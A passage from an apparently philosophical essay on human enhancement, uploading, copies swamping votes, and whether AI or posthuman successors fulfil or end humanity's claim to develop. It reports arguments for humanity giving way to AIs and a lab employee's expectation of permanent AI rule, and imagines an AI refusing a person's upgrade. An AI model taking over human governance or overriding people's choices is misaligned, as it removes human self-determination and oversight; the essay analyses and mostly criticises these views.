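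Teaching usually connects the generations, but it is not the kind of continuity that might make Ruth the same person as the schoolteacher. A student who comes to believe everything her teacher believes continues a culture, but she is still someone else. Nor does anyone have to be taught to belong to humanity. A baby who dies a week after birth has learned almost nothing, and nobody doubts that she was part of humanity. The defender's answer works better for humanity as a whole, which would be missing something if no generation taught the next.

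### Generations that start from scratch

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us reason to sustain it. Finneron-Burns reports that Frick ends by imagining successive human generations that each start from nothing, unaware that any earlier generation existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity'" would be lost.

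The loss is easiest to see in long projects. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished, a separate reason from the loss of future welfare. Frick's people can never finish anything that takes longer than a lifetime, because nobody knows that anyone began it. Each generation might be happy and discover geometry for itself, but the next would have to discover it again. Their abilities have no cap and nobody keeps them in a reserve, but their knowledge and culture would hardly develop.

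Descent seems to preserve something even after all contact between generations has ended. Suppose one generation digs up a library that an earlier one left behind. Its members would be reading their own ancestors' books, and could take up the unfinished work as theirs. Visitors from another planet could learn just as much from the library, but it would not be their ancestors' work. However, descent does not by itself allow one generation to build on another.

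The speed of replacement matters too. An ordinary human population replaces its members over roughly a lifetime, so each year's newcomers join a much larger number of people who already know the language and customs. If a whole population left at once and strangers moved in, nobody would be there to teach them. Newcomers might also go untaught if the old members stayed but were vastly outnumbered.

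### Four possible ties

A newcomer could be tied to a group by descent from its members, by upbringing among them, or by shared memories and culture. They could also be tied by mutual recognition, if the members accept the newcomer as one of their own and the newcomer accepts them. In most human families these ties occur together, but technology could separate them.

| Case | Descent | Upbringing | Shared memory and culture | Mutual recognition |
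|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who enhances herself for a thousand years | Yes | Yes, long ago | Only what she has kept | Likely at first, uncertain later |
| A child whom two uploads design | Yes, if they draw on their own minds | Yes, if they raise her | Yes, as she learns | Likely once she is old enough |
| An AI that grows up in a human community | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| An AI that engineers build from a dead person's records | Disputed | No | As much as the records contain | Depends on the family and the AI |
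| An upload with many copies | Yes, for every copy | Yes, but only once for all of them | Yes, but mostly one person's memories many times over | Likely among the copies, doubtful from others |

Descent is an easy condition for a long-enhanced person to meet. At the rate in Ruth's example, where she keeps 90 percent of the remaining links each decade, she has about 3 in 100,000 of the original links after a thousand years, but she still descends from the woman who bought the first upgrade. Anyone who bases the group's continuity on descent alone has to count her as a member, even if she has less in common with her neighbors than the local AIs do.

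The designed child is an unusual newborn, so she doesn't need her parents' memories to belong. But if her parents, the two uploads, choose all her features from a catalog and take nothing from their own minds, she descends from them no more closely than an AI descends from its engineers. She is then their daughter mainly because they bring her up. If upbringing is enough for her to belong, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for an AI that grows up in a human community.

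Some writers accept that conclusion, or something near it. People often defend helping fellow citizens before foreigners by saying that we may favor those who are closely integrated into our communities. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that this principle would also cover AIs who had become administrators, advisers or personal assistants, since our social ties to them might be closer than our ties to distant human strangers. In *Eigenism*, a theory of what humans and AIs have reason to care about, Hendrycks (2026) describes AIs that have taken on roles and formed lasting relationships as carriers of a community's identity alongside its human members. He would restrict an AI's autonomy until it had become part of the community, and would admit new AIs only as fast as the community could absorb them. Frick's generations suggest a good reason for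 the limit on speed, but Hendrycks doesn't say who would judge when an AI had become part of the community.

An AI built from a dead person's records faces a different difficulty, because even if it is the same person, the property may now rightfully belong to the heirs. Suppose a woman dies in 1990 and her children inherit her house. A century later, engineers build a mind from her letters, recordings and home movies, and it remembers the house as its own. Even if this mind were the same woman, which philosophers could dispute, her great-grandchildren would have a good case for keeping the house, because it passed to their family long ago under a rule that everyone accepted.

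Mutual recognition lets communities decide for themselves who belongs, which seems attractive, but requiring it from the start would exclude newborns, who can't recognize anyone. Majorities have also refused to recognize people who plainly did belong, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that arguments for privileging humans over digital minds may resemble the discredited doctrines behind such refusals. Engineers could also manufacture recognition by designing minds that were eager to accept their makers. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design new minds that reliably support human privileges, and compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. Their example concerns consent, but built-in recognition would be equally weak evidence that two groups had become one.

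For a group that wants to keep developing, upbringing is the most important of these ties. Descent explains why Frick's generations are still human, but they can't build on one another's work because no generation raises the next with any knowledge of the past. If we mainly care about continuing people's projects and discoveries, an AI that grew up among us might do that better than a distant descendant who had forgotten them. Someone who cares more about kinship can reasonably give descent greater weight, and the newborn argument doesn't show that they would be wrong.

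### Copies and headcounts

An upload with many copies satisfies most of these tests, but the tests don't determine how much the copies should count. Suppose a community has 10,000 members, each with one vote and an equal share in a common fund. One member, an upload, makes 90,000 copies of herself, so the copies are now 90 percent of the community's 100,000 members. Even 9,999 copies would have been enough to win elections, because she and they would have 10,000 votes against the other members' 9,999.

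Ordinary reproduction can also change who is in the majority, but slowly. A family that doubled every 30 years would need about 500 years to grow from one person to 90,000. Shulman and Bostrom observe that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

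Copying would first undermine equal shares. Suppose the fund pays out 10,000 units a year, a biological human needs half a unit to live, and an upload needs a twentieth. Before the copying, everyone receives one unit. Afterwards everyone receives a tenth of a unit, which is twice what an upload needs but only a fifth of what a human needs. Each new copy's share would still cover its needs until the community reached 200,000 members. Shulman and Bostrom predict that if digital minds have as strong a claim to a universal basic income as humans, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. Paying people according to how much good the money would do them wouldn't help the humans either, because the cost of keeping one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

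A vote among the 100,000 could not be relied on to correct this, since the copies would outvote everyone else. Even unselfish copies would do so, because they would begin with the same opinions. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules by asking whether we would accept them among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many babies each person could make, or require parents to post a bond covering the cost of raising them. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might require the creator of the copies to share one vote with them. In the community of 10,000, the upload and her copies would then share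 one vote, about 1/90,000 each, and the other members would keep their influence. If the fund followed the same rule, every other member would still receive one unit, but each copy would receive far too little to run on. The upload would have to find the money elsewhere or make fewer copies.

A rule that an upload's copies must share a single vote is fair on the first day but becomes less fair over time. After 30 years, one copy may be a composer with two children and another may run a farm, and neither may agree with the original about anything. Making them share a vote would then be as strange as making children share their parents' votes. But if every copy received a full vote after 18 years, an upload could take over the community by copying herself and waiting. A rule about votes therefore probably has to go with a limit on how many copies anyone may make.

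A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom don't clearly separate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human because it gets more well-being from the same resources. Or many digital minds might outweigh humans together, although none has a stronger claim than a human does. Copying produces only the second kind of advantage, because no copy has a better claim to a place in the community than its original had. Whether 90,000 ordinary claims should prevail over 9,999 depends on what is being claimed. Numbers seem relevant if both groups need rescuing from a fire, but if the question is who controls the community's future, it matters that one member deliberately created the majority.

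Bostrom and Shulman hold that origin makes no difference to moral status, but they allow laws that limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, but not that of similar minds with a different origin. They support equal status and still let a being's history affect what it may claim.

### Tracing descendants and recognizing heirs

In these cases, it is easy to confuse tracing which later beings came from an earlier one, and what they kept, with deciding which of them should count as its heirs. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) separates the two tasks mathematically. Its main examples are AI systems that developers retrain or copy, but it also covers institutions and biological lines.

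Shkrob starts with a series of states and the changes between them. Someone chooses a feature to follow through the series, such as honesty for an AI or, for Ruth, the schoolteacher's love for her daughter. For each change, a relation specifies which features afterwards count as descendants of the one before. A feature may have no descendants, one or several. The relations combine step by step, so the descendants after two changes are the descendants of the first change's descendants.

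A line is "preserved" if the feature has exactly one descendant at every stage, "diluted" if it always has at least one but at some stage has more than one, and "dead" if at some stage it has none. One copying event makes a line diluted, even if someone later deletes every copy but one, because the term describes the line's whole history. "Diluted" doesn't imply that the copies are weaker or worse than the original. A dead line stays dead under the same description. If engineers later built a similar mind from records, it would count as a new start in Shkrob's framework unless someone changed the description, for example by counting the records as carriers of the feature.

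Shkrob distinguishes four questions about any such line:

- Which features does the description follow?
- Which later features are compatible with descent from an earlier one?
- Which of them actually come into existence?
- Which of them does some authority recognize as continuing the original?

A clinic's files might show whether scanning a schoolteacher could produce a faithful upload and whether it did, but they would not show whether a court should treat the upload as the schoolteacher's heir.

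The paper's result about copies applies to rules that use only the structure of the history. Two copies are interchangeable if swapping them throughout the description leaves every state, change and line of descent unchanged. A rule based only on structure can't distinguish such copies, so it must recognize both or neither. Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The equation *x*² + 1 = 0 has two solutions, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them everywhere leaves all the relations with the real numbers unchanged. Mathematicians call one of them *i*, but nothing in the structure determines which one.

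This matters whenever only one heir can inherit. Shkrob describes an agent that holds delegated authority and is replaced by two copies, only one of which can exercise it. There are three ways to choose between them. The first is to describe the copies in more detail until a difference appears, such as a memory that only one has. The second is to add an outside rule, such as giving the authority to whichever copy the log lists first. The third is to change what needs deciding, by running only one copy or considering only one as a candidate. Each makes a choice possible without showing that it is justified. For example, one trivial memory would be enough to tell the copies apart, but it would be a poor reason to give one of them all the authority.

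Making the copies share a vote avoids the problem because it treats them all alike. The result also applies only to exact symmetry, which would usually disappear soon after copying, as the copies' experiences diverge. It would not show, for example, that a biological original and her upload have equal claims to her house.

Shkrob's framework does not classify the case that matters most for Ruth. It tracks lines as they continue, branch or end, but her line and the AI's began separately and have converged. If two features develop into the same later feature, Shkrob counts both lines as preserved, even though the difference between them has disappeared. The paper leaves such convergence to future work. It also only sketches how to handle a successor that combines two predecessors, which would include the uploads' designed child and every ordinary baby.

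The framework does help locate the disagreement about Ruth, which is over whether the description of a being should include its history. If the description covers only present features, Ruth and the AI can occupy the same point, and any rule that judges points must give them the same verdict. Including how they came to have those features puts them at different points, so a rule may recognize one and not the other. Someone has to choose between these descriptions before applying the mathematics, and insisting that only present features count assumes what step 4 of the argument was supposed to establish.

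### Continuation by degrees

Shkrob asks whether or not a feature has descendants, while Hendrycks thinks continuation comes in degrees. In his view, a person or an AI is a pattern of information, and others continue that pattern to the extent that they carry it. He thinks an agent should value an outcome by multiplying each being's well-being by its connectedness to the agent's own pattern, then adding the results.

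To measure connectedness, imagine the pattern as a set of tiles, each holding some independent piece of information. If several beings hold the same tile, they divide the credit for it equally. The connectedness of a being *i* to a pattern *u* is then

*c* = (1 / *H*(*u*)) × Σ *H*(*X*) / *n*(*X*).

Here *H*(*u*) is the amount of information in the whole pattern, *H*(*X*) is the amount in tile *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of beings who hold that tile. The sum covers the tiles that *i* shares with the pattern. A memory that only a husband and wife hold contributes half its information to each of them, while knowledge of English contributes almost nothing to any one speaker.

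Hendrycks estimates, for illustration, that about 58 percent of a typical person's pattern is in herself, 9.3 percent in her spouse and 8.5 percent in an only child. A companion AI that had shared her life would hold 7 percent, if it were sentient, and a best friend 2 percent. A stranger from the same culture would hold less than a billionth of a percent. These numbers depend on the time spent together and the rates of forgetting, which Hendrycks calls informed guesses, so the gap between the child and the AI means little. The estimates do show that a measure of shared information can place an AI almost level with someone's own child.

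The measure works poorly for newborns. A day-old baby has shared almost no private history with anyone, so she would probably score far below a companion AI that her mother had confided in for ten years. The scores might fairly reflect how much of the mother's past each of them carries, but they are a bad guide to which one she has more reason to save, and an even worse guide to which one belongs to humanity. A defender of the measure could count the information that the child will come to share, but a new AI might come to share just as much.

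Dividing the credit among the copies may solve the problem they pose. At the moment of copying, 90,001 identical minds share whatever was distinctive about the upload, and their combined credit for it is no greater than hers was before. Hendrycks infers that deleting the extra copies would be more like closing browser tabs than killing people, just as shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would not destroy the play. Like Walker's comparison to a play, this argument is convincing only if a copy has no experiences to lose. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would mean that every copy has experiences to lose from the start. Hendrycks accepts that deleting the copies becomes harder to justify as their lives diverge.

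The division of credit also protects the community less than it seems to. Credit for common knowledge, such as the language, laws and customs that all 10,000 members know, is split equally among everyone who has it. The upload held one ten-thousandth of this credit before the copying, and she and her copies hold 90 percent of it afterwards. Hendrycks shows that adding a huge number of barely happy strangers would therefore make the community worse off by his measure, since credit would move to them from people whose lives were better. But if the newcomers were happier than the people they joined, the same calculation would count the change as an improvement, even if a member had made them as copies of herself in order to swamp the community.

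Granting humanity's claim by degrees works better for some parts of it than for others. A fund can pay half a share, and a law could let a copy's vote grow from a tiny fraction to a whole one as its life diverged from the original's. An inheritance can go mostly to a daughter and partly to an AI that cared for her mother. But protection from being killed can't sensibly come in fractions, and neither can membership for a newcomer. A week-old baby has both in full, despite having hardly any of the shared history that Hendrycks measures.

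## Whether becoming like the successors would fulfil humanity's claim or end it

A hypothetical mountain village wins the right to run its own school so that it can develop. The school is good, and its pupils learn trades and languages their parents never knew. Over a century most of them move to the city, until nobody speaks the village dialect and the last houses stand empty. One great-grandchild of the villagers says the school gave them everything they had hoped for, and her cousin says it ended the village. They agree about what happened but disagree about what the right was for.

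If everyone did what Ruth did, people looking back on it could disagree in the same way.

### Two verdicts on one history

On the fulfilment view, people satisfy a claim to develop by developing, whatever they become. A child has a claim to grow up, and nobody thinks she has lost out when she becomes an adult and the child is gone. A claim that required people to remain recognizably human would be narrower than a claim to open-ended development. On this view, Ruth has used the claim more fully than almost anyone.

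On the extinction view, a claim lapses once the thing it existed for is gone. A charity set up to maintain a lighthouse has no purpose once the lighthouse is destroyed, even if its trustees are thriving. Humanity has a claim to develop because human lives, with their particular loves, jokes and griefs, are worth continuing. Someone who agrees with Finneron-Burns that humanity needs human bodies will think the claim lapses when the last human body dies. Posthumans may have claims of their own, but those would be new ones.

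Both sides can accept that Ruth lives well, descends from the schoolteacher and chose every change. They disagree only about whether the claim protects its holders, whatever they are like, or a way of living they happened to have. On the first view, no change in the holders can defeat the claim while they or their heirs still exist, but on the second, enough change defeats it even if every holder survives.

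The usual grounds for the claim favor the holders, because welfare, freedom and achievement matter to whoever has them and none requires a human form. The extinction view needs a different ground, such as Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. But that is a reason to preserve human life, so it is an odd basis for a claim to *change* without a fixed endpoint. A defender of the extinction view can answer that people who love a musical tradition want it to grow without turning into something else. That wish is coherent, but it is for development within limits.

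### From a permission to a duty

Some arguments go further and imply that people ought to give way to something better. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that prospective parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. According to Rueda, Savulescu applied similar reasoning to posthumans in 2009, suggesting that because they could live longer and better than we do, there might be a case for creating or saving "such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing human ones.

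Rueda turns this into a principle in order to test it. Savulescu's rule applies only to people who will have children, but humanity as a whole meets that condition because most people want it to have descendants. Under the resulting Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, humanity has a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than the human one.

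The step from there to extinction requires strict impartiality. A classical utilitarian wants the greatest total happiness, regardless of who has it. Suppose a posthuman life contains twice the welfare of a human one. Replacing ten billion humans with six billion posthumans would then raise the total by a fifth. The utilitarian R. M. Hare held that the interests of possible happy people count too, so on his view the posthumans matter even though they don't exist yet. By this reasoning, humanity would have a duty to bring itself to an end. Rueda means the end of humanity as a collective, so nobody would have to die early.

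Rueda thinks three objections defeat the principle. One is that many people would refuse to take part. A program meant to replace humanity would probably leave two populations side by side, perhaps with one dominating the other, and the harms of that transition count against the goal. A defender could say a mixed world is still better than a world without posthumans, but the principle's goal was to replace everyone.

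The program would also be unjust between generations. People living through the transition would bear its burdens, as would the animals used in the experiments, and the money could have gone to fighting poverty or climate change. The main benefits would go to beings who may never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the program halfway. A utilitarian can reply that the people who bore the burdens would get some enhancements too, and that enough posthuman bliss would outweigh any burden. Rueda thinks it unfair and perhaps irrational to risk so much for such an uncertain benefit.

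The remaining objection, which Rueda calls the alignment problem, is that nobody knows what posthumans would value. This worry is close to Agar's species-relativism. People look after animals whose interests differ from their own, but they can study those animals' preferences, which they cannot do with beings that do not exist. Bostrom answers that we can start from things we already value, such as intelligence and health. His answer is hard to reconcile with the transhumanist idea that we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. Posthumans might even find their own lives inadequate and make way for something better, and each successor might do the same without end.

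If AIs did most of the research, enhancement might become cheap, and the fairness objection would be much weaker. The alignment problem would remain, but it is mainly an objection to planning other people's lives. Ruth judges each upgrade by the values she has at the time, and she can change course. Rueda's objections therefore refute the claim that there is a duty to transform humanity, but they don't show that people may not transform themselves.

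### Whether accepting transformation means accepting replacement

The prospect of doubling welfare is a reason to create posthumans, but it is a reason to end humanity only if humans and posthumans compete for the same resources. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller adds the premise that they do, and drops the requirement that the better beings descend from us.

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build minds like ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but without our cruelty or our decay in old age. The argument starts from the judgment, which most people share, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving a ruined climate to future people, even though different people would have existed if we had acted otherwise. This can't be wrong because it makes particular people worse off, so it must be wrong because we would be choosing a future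 with less well-being over one with more. If so, we have the same kind of reason to choose a much better future when we would have to sacrifice little for it.

Humans need farmland and living space, and artificial creatures might produce more well-being from the same resources. Shiller concludes that, once such creatures are possible, humanity should let itself die out. The proposal involves no force or suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Anyone who wanted children could still have them. Shiller says this would be the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't call it an obligation.

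People could try to perfect themselves instead. Shiller replies that evolved bodies are hard to repair and that even perfected humans would use too many resources. Neither objection applies much to Ruth, who needs no farmland and runs on the same hardware as the AI. If she is as happy as the AI and uses no more resources, Shiller's argument gives no reason to replace her or to prefer her. For the sake of diversity, Shiller would allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities, which would be close to a static reserve.

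Anyone who welcomes Ruth's future only because it contains more well-being should be equally pleased with a future of AIs that contains as much. But most people who want enhancement want it for themselves. A patient who hopes for a cure would not be consoled if the hospital gave her bed to someone healthier, even if that made the ward just as healthy, because only the cure would help her.

The distinction between transformation and replacement depends on whether Ruth survived. If the scan killed the schoolteacher, she was replaced and gained nothing from the centuries that followed. Her survival also becomes more doubtful as her connectedness to her earlier self fades. Heavy editing of embryos raises the same doubt, because it may produce a different child from the one who would have been born, and so make nobody better off than she would have been. Parents can still want to raise children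 of their own and to see what they care about continue in them. So one can consistently accept transformation and reject replacement, but only if one thinks that particular people, or the ties between them, matter as well as the quality of lives.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller thinks attachment to our species is a bias, like favoring one's own race or sex. Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, rejects the comparison. He agrees that human beings have no importance to the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. Human beings are important to us. People regularly give "it's a human being" as a reason without relying on any further reason. Racists, by contrast, find that "he's black" isn't enough when they have to justify themselves, so they invent facts about the intelligence or morals of the people they exclude.

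Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much self-assertion by a species leads to instability, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as much of our culture as necessary. Some people collaborate on principle, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". If the aliens decided that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone, the principled collaborators could not safely object, because their reluctance might be another human prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?" Shiller would be a principled collaborator if the aliens were AIs.

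Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, think loyalty to humanity may be reasonable but is weak. Williams had pointed out that we rush to rescue human beings from a burning building without knowing anything else about them. Pugh and colleagues reply that the case for a rescue seems much weaker if everyone inside is permanently unconscious, which suggests that we care about persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness. They would save a friendly extraterrestrial who was a person over an unconscious human. If the human was also a person, they think a rescuer might permissibly choose the human, because humans share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, sides with Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why Williams's view seems so misguided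 to transhumanists.

The unconscious victims are a good counterexample to Williams, but even a weak loyalty can break a tie. If enhanced humans and AIs would live equally well, people may prefer a future that belongs to beings like Ruth, who came out of that shared history. An AI that learned from human writing shares some of the cultural part of that history, so the preference would be a matter of degree, and it could not excuse treating the AI badly.

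Williams might also have had misgivings about Ruth, since he warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". Pugh and colleagues answer that people can try to improve themselves without hating what they are. They add that aging destroys much of what people value in being human, which longer life would preserve. Williams's warning fits some enhancements. Someone who erased her whole character because she despised it might be ashamed of being human, though the schoolteacher who repaired her memory was not.

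### How people get there

The great-grandchildren could make progress in their quarrel by finding out how the village emptied. It would look like the school's success if families left one at a time because they wanted to, and anyone who preferred the mountains could stay and live decently. It would not if the mine closed, the shop followed, and the last families left because they could not feed their children.

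Universal enhancement could likewise fulfil humanity's claim or end it, depending on whether people chose it freely or competition forced them into it, whether they could have stopped, and whether those who declined could still live well.

A choice may not be free even if nobody forces it. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and a job is worth 10 to whoever gets it. An enhancement makes people better at the work but spoils their pleasure in music, a loss of 3. Employers hire enhanced applicants first and choose at random among equals. The table shows what one applicant can expect.

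| | Nobody else enhances | Everyone else enhances |
|---|---|---|
| She stays as she is | 5 | 0 |
| She enhances | 7 | 2 |

She does better by enhancing, whatever the others do. The others are in the same position, so everyone enhances, and each can expect 2 instead of 5. They all chose the operation, but they would all have been better off if nobody could have had it. The model leaves out any extra wealth that better workers would produce, so it applies best to abilities that are useful mainly for outdoing other people.

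AIs that kept improving would add to the pressure. Musk appeals to this pressure when he argues that people must merge with AI or become obsolete, and someone who uploads for that reason alone is in the applicant's position.

People can also become unable to stop upgrading themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts being unable to change one's goals as a way of losing it. On this definition, humans can lose control even if no AI gains it. The paper also cites an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that incentives could pull the economy, culture and governments away from what humans want. If every pause in upgrading meant ruin, a population would have lost control of its own development, even if it enjoyed the upgrades.

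An upgrade might also remove the wish to stop upgrading. If a clinic sold implants that made customers want the next implant, their enthusiasm afterwards would be poor evidence that they had chosen well. Unless people knew about this effect beforehand and could refuse, the change would fail Mogensen's test, which requires a change to be of a kind that people could endorse.

Shiller's proposal shows that a free choice is not enough to fulfil humanity's claim. If people decided, under no pressure, to have no children and leave the world to AIs, they could meet all these conditions. But they would have given up the claim without fulfilling it, just as someone who gives away her concert ticket gives up her seat without hearing the concert. The claim can be fulfilled only if somebody is still there to hold it, whether Ruth, her descendants or others who have joined humanity. Nobody can give up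 another person's share, so anyone who went on having children would keep the claim alive.

A defender of the extinction view can correctly reply that people's free choices might still destroy something irreplaceable. If a village's dialect died out this way, for example, everyone might miss it. But a loss does not always violate someone's claim. If people freely give up a way of life, nobody has wronged them, and those who mourn it can try to keep it going themselves.

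### A divided future

Some people would probably choose to remain unenhanced. In an essay for The Conversation, Anders Sandberg, who studies possible futures, predicts that humanity will split into several species. Even if enhancement became as cheap as mobile phones, he expects that some people would refuse it on principle and take pride in being normal. The most enhanced would gradually become one or more posthuman species, alongside a species of holdouts who called themselves the "real humans".

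Sandberg imagines that in the year one million, fewer humans than today live on a largely wild Earth. He also imagines trillions of artificial minds, some in data centers in the Sahara and most in orbit around the Sun. Nobody can forecast that far ahead, but this split between humans and artificial minds requires only that people keep disagreeing about enhancement.

In such a world, humanity's claim would be divided between the enhanced, who had used their part to become something new, and the holdouts, who were using theirs to go on as humans. Neither the fulfilment view nor the extinction view would be right about humanity as a whole. Sandberg also describes people who value "the human project", an unbroken chain from our Paleolithic ancestors to our future selves. They would probably accept strange biological descendants but think that software people had gone too far. In a divided world,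 they could continue the chain without stopping others from leaving it.

The holdouts would depend on their neighbors. Sandberg compares them to the Amish, whose humble way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. The Amish show that a powerful society can tolerate a small, old-fashioned one, but they are citizens of that society and need much the same things as everyone else in it. Software minds could get far more thought out of each kilogram of matter and watt of sunlight than humans can, so they might see a holdout's farm as wasteful. Apart from the threats of our own time, Sandberg expects that if biological humans die out, the most likely cause will be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts with posthuman species.

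A protected village could also become a static reserve, depending on whether its inhabitants are free to leave and, if they stay, to change it. For example, a holdout's daughter would live in a reserve if the village's guardians hid the possibility of uploading from her or refused to let her go, but not if she learned about it at sixteen and could choose it later.

The two branches might also disagree about who is entitled to humanity's share of resources. If present humanity should control 10 percent of all resources, as Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest, the holdouts could say that "present humanity" means them. Ruth could answer that it includes her too, because she was alive when the share was set.

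### Successors as insurance

People might also have to choose heirs because nobody was going to survive. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suppose that climate change or an incurable virus is slowly killing everyone. They propose preparing humanoid robots as successors, each of which would imitate a particular person by learning that person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so it can replace her if she dies. Since nobody could build billions of these robots, Lavazza and Vilaça would have an algorithm choose whom to copy.

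They doubt that the robots would be conscious, but think robots without consciousness would still preserve part of humanity's value. The robots could keep human knowledge and behave well towards one another. They might even restart life from its chemical components and steer its evolution towards beings like us.

In the reply *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, but grants that some insurance is sensible. Erler's greater doubt is whether successors without consciousness would be worth much. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Erler thinks the case for conscious successors would be much stronger. If people also survived as those successors, the extinction would be "benign", because humanity would disappear but its individual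 members would survive. This would happen if everyone followed Ruth's example and if uploading preserved the person.

Erler's doubt seems right about the robots' own existence, but it does not apply to their possible use in restarting life. A seed bank is worth building even though it has no experiences. The robots would not fulfil humanity's claim themselves, unless achievements matter even when nobody experiences them, but they would preserve a chance that somebody could take up that claim again.

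In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives could have more meaning if humanlike lives continued after we died, and that artificial offspring could provide those lives. This reason for making heirs applies even if humanity faces no catastrophe. Biological children could also provide those lives, so it is a reason to have artificial descendants as well as human ones, not instead of them.

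### Who holds these views now

In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor". Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes his definition of a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. Faggella calls creating one the great and ultimately only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) rejects succession after once believing in it, but still finds the arguments for it compelling. Shapiro understands Faggella to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

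Musk's position is less clear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls a post from August 2014 in which he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post from October 5, 2026, in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say there that humans should disappear, and he has also argued for merging with AI. But he presented the boot loader's role as something to fear in 2014 and as one that could count as success in 2026.

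Other people want to transform themselves. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time when asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes. He also said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. But he did not want to upload, because he would rather have his body than a computer program that simulates him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has signed up with a startup to have his brain preserved for uploading, according to Torres.

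Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom's coauthor on the ethics of AI, as saying he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. He describes a forced choice and does not recommend the sacrifice.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the popular label "AI successionism" hides how many people reject succession by AIs but still want posthumans, as transformed human beings, to take over from our species. Torres regards both those people and the supporters of AI succession as pro-extinctionists. Torres is right that *Homo sapiens* could end either way, but for people now alive, hoping to live on in an altered form is very different from hoping to make way for a machine. Torres would reply that an upload is not the person who was scanned. If so,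 uploading is replacement too, but the reply does not apply to Thiel, who wants to keep his body.

Some people who build AI do not expect anyone to have a choice. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI, benevolent if all goes well, to rule over humanity permanently. The employee does not prefer this outcome, but thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence from arriving and sees no other way for things to go afterwards. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that such thinking was not unusual. Teslo argues that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. If the employee is right, people who later upload because they can't otherwise keep up will have had little real choice, however well they live afterwards.

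## Whether successors could justly limit human enhancement

If AIs came to rule humanity, as that lab employee expects, they could also stop people from enhancing themselves. Suppose Ruth applies for the computing power she needs for her next upgrade, and the AI that runs the data centers refuses. It might refuse because it thinks the upgrade would be bad for her or would make her a danger to other people. Liberal societies treat these reasons differently. They let a competent adult risk her own life by climbing a dangerous mountain, but they don't let her endanger her neighbors by keeping dynamite in an apartment building.

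### Whether greater ability gives authority

Societies restrict some adults for their own good. For example, a court may appoint a guardian for a woman with a severe intellectual disability, and she then can't sell her house without the guardian's consent. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that a cognitively enhanced majority could justify restricting ordinary people's liberties in the same way.

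Competence depends partly on what people have to cope with. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but badly in a large city. If enhanced minds filled the world with million-word contracts and markets that changed every millisecond, an ordinary adult who managed her own money might soon lose it all. A right to live in a society simple enough for her would protect her, but few societies now recognize such a right for people with intellectual disabilities.

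The usual liberal answer is that competence is a threshold. Anyone who can understand a decision, weigh its consequences and keep to her choice may run her own life, and people far above the threshold have no authority over people just above it. A Nobel laureate has no right to take over her neighbor's finances, even if she would manage them better. But this doesn't fully answer Wikler, because the threshold could rise as society became more complicated.

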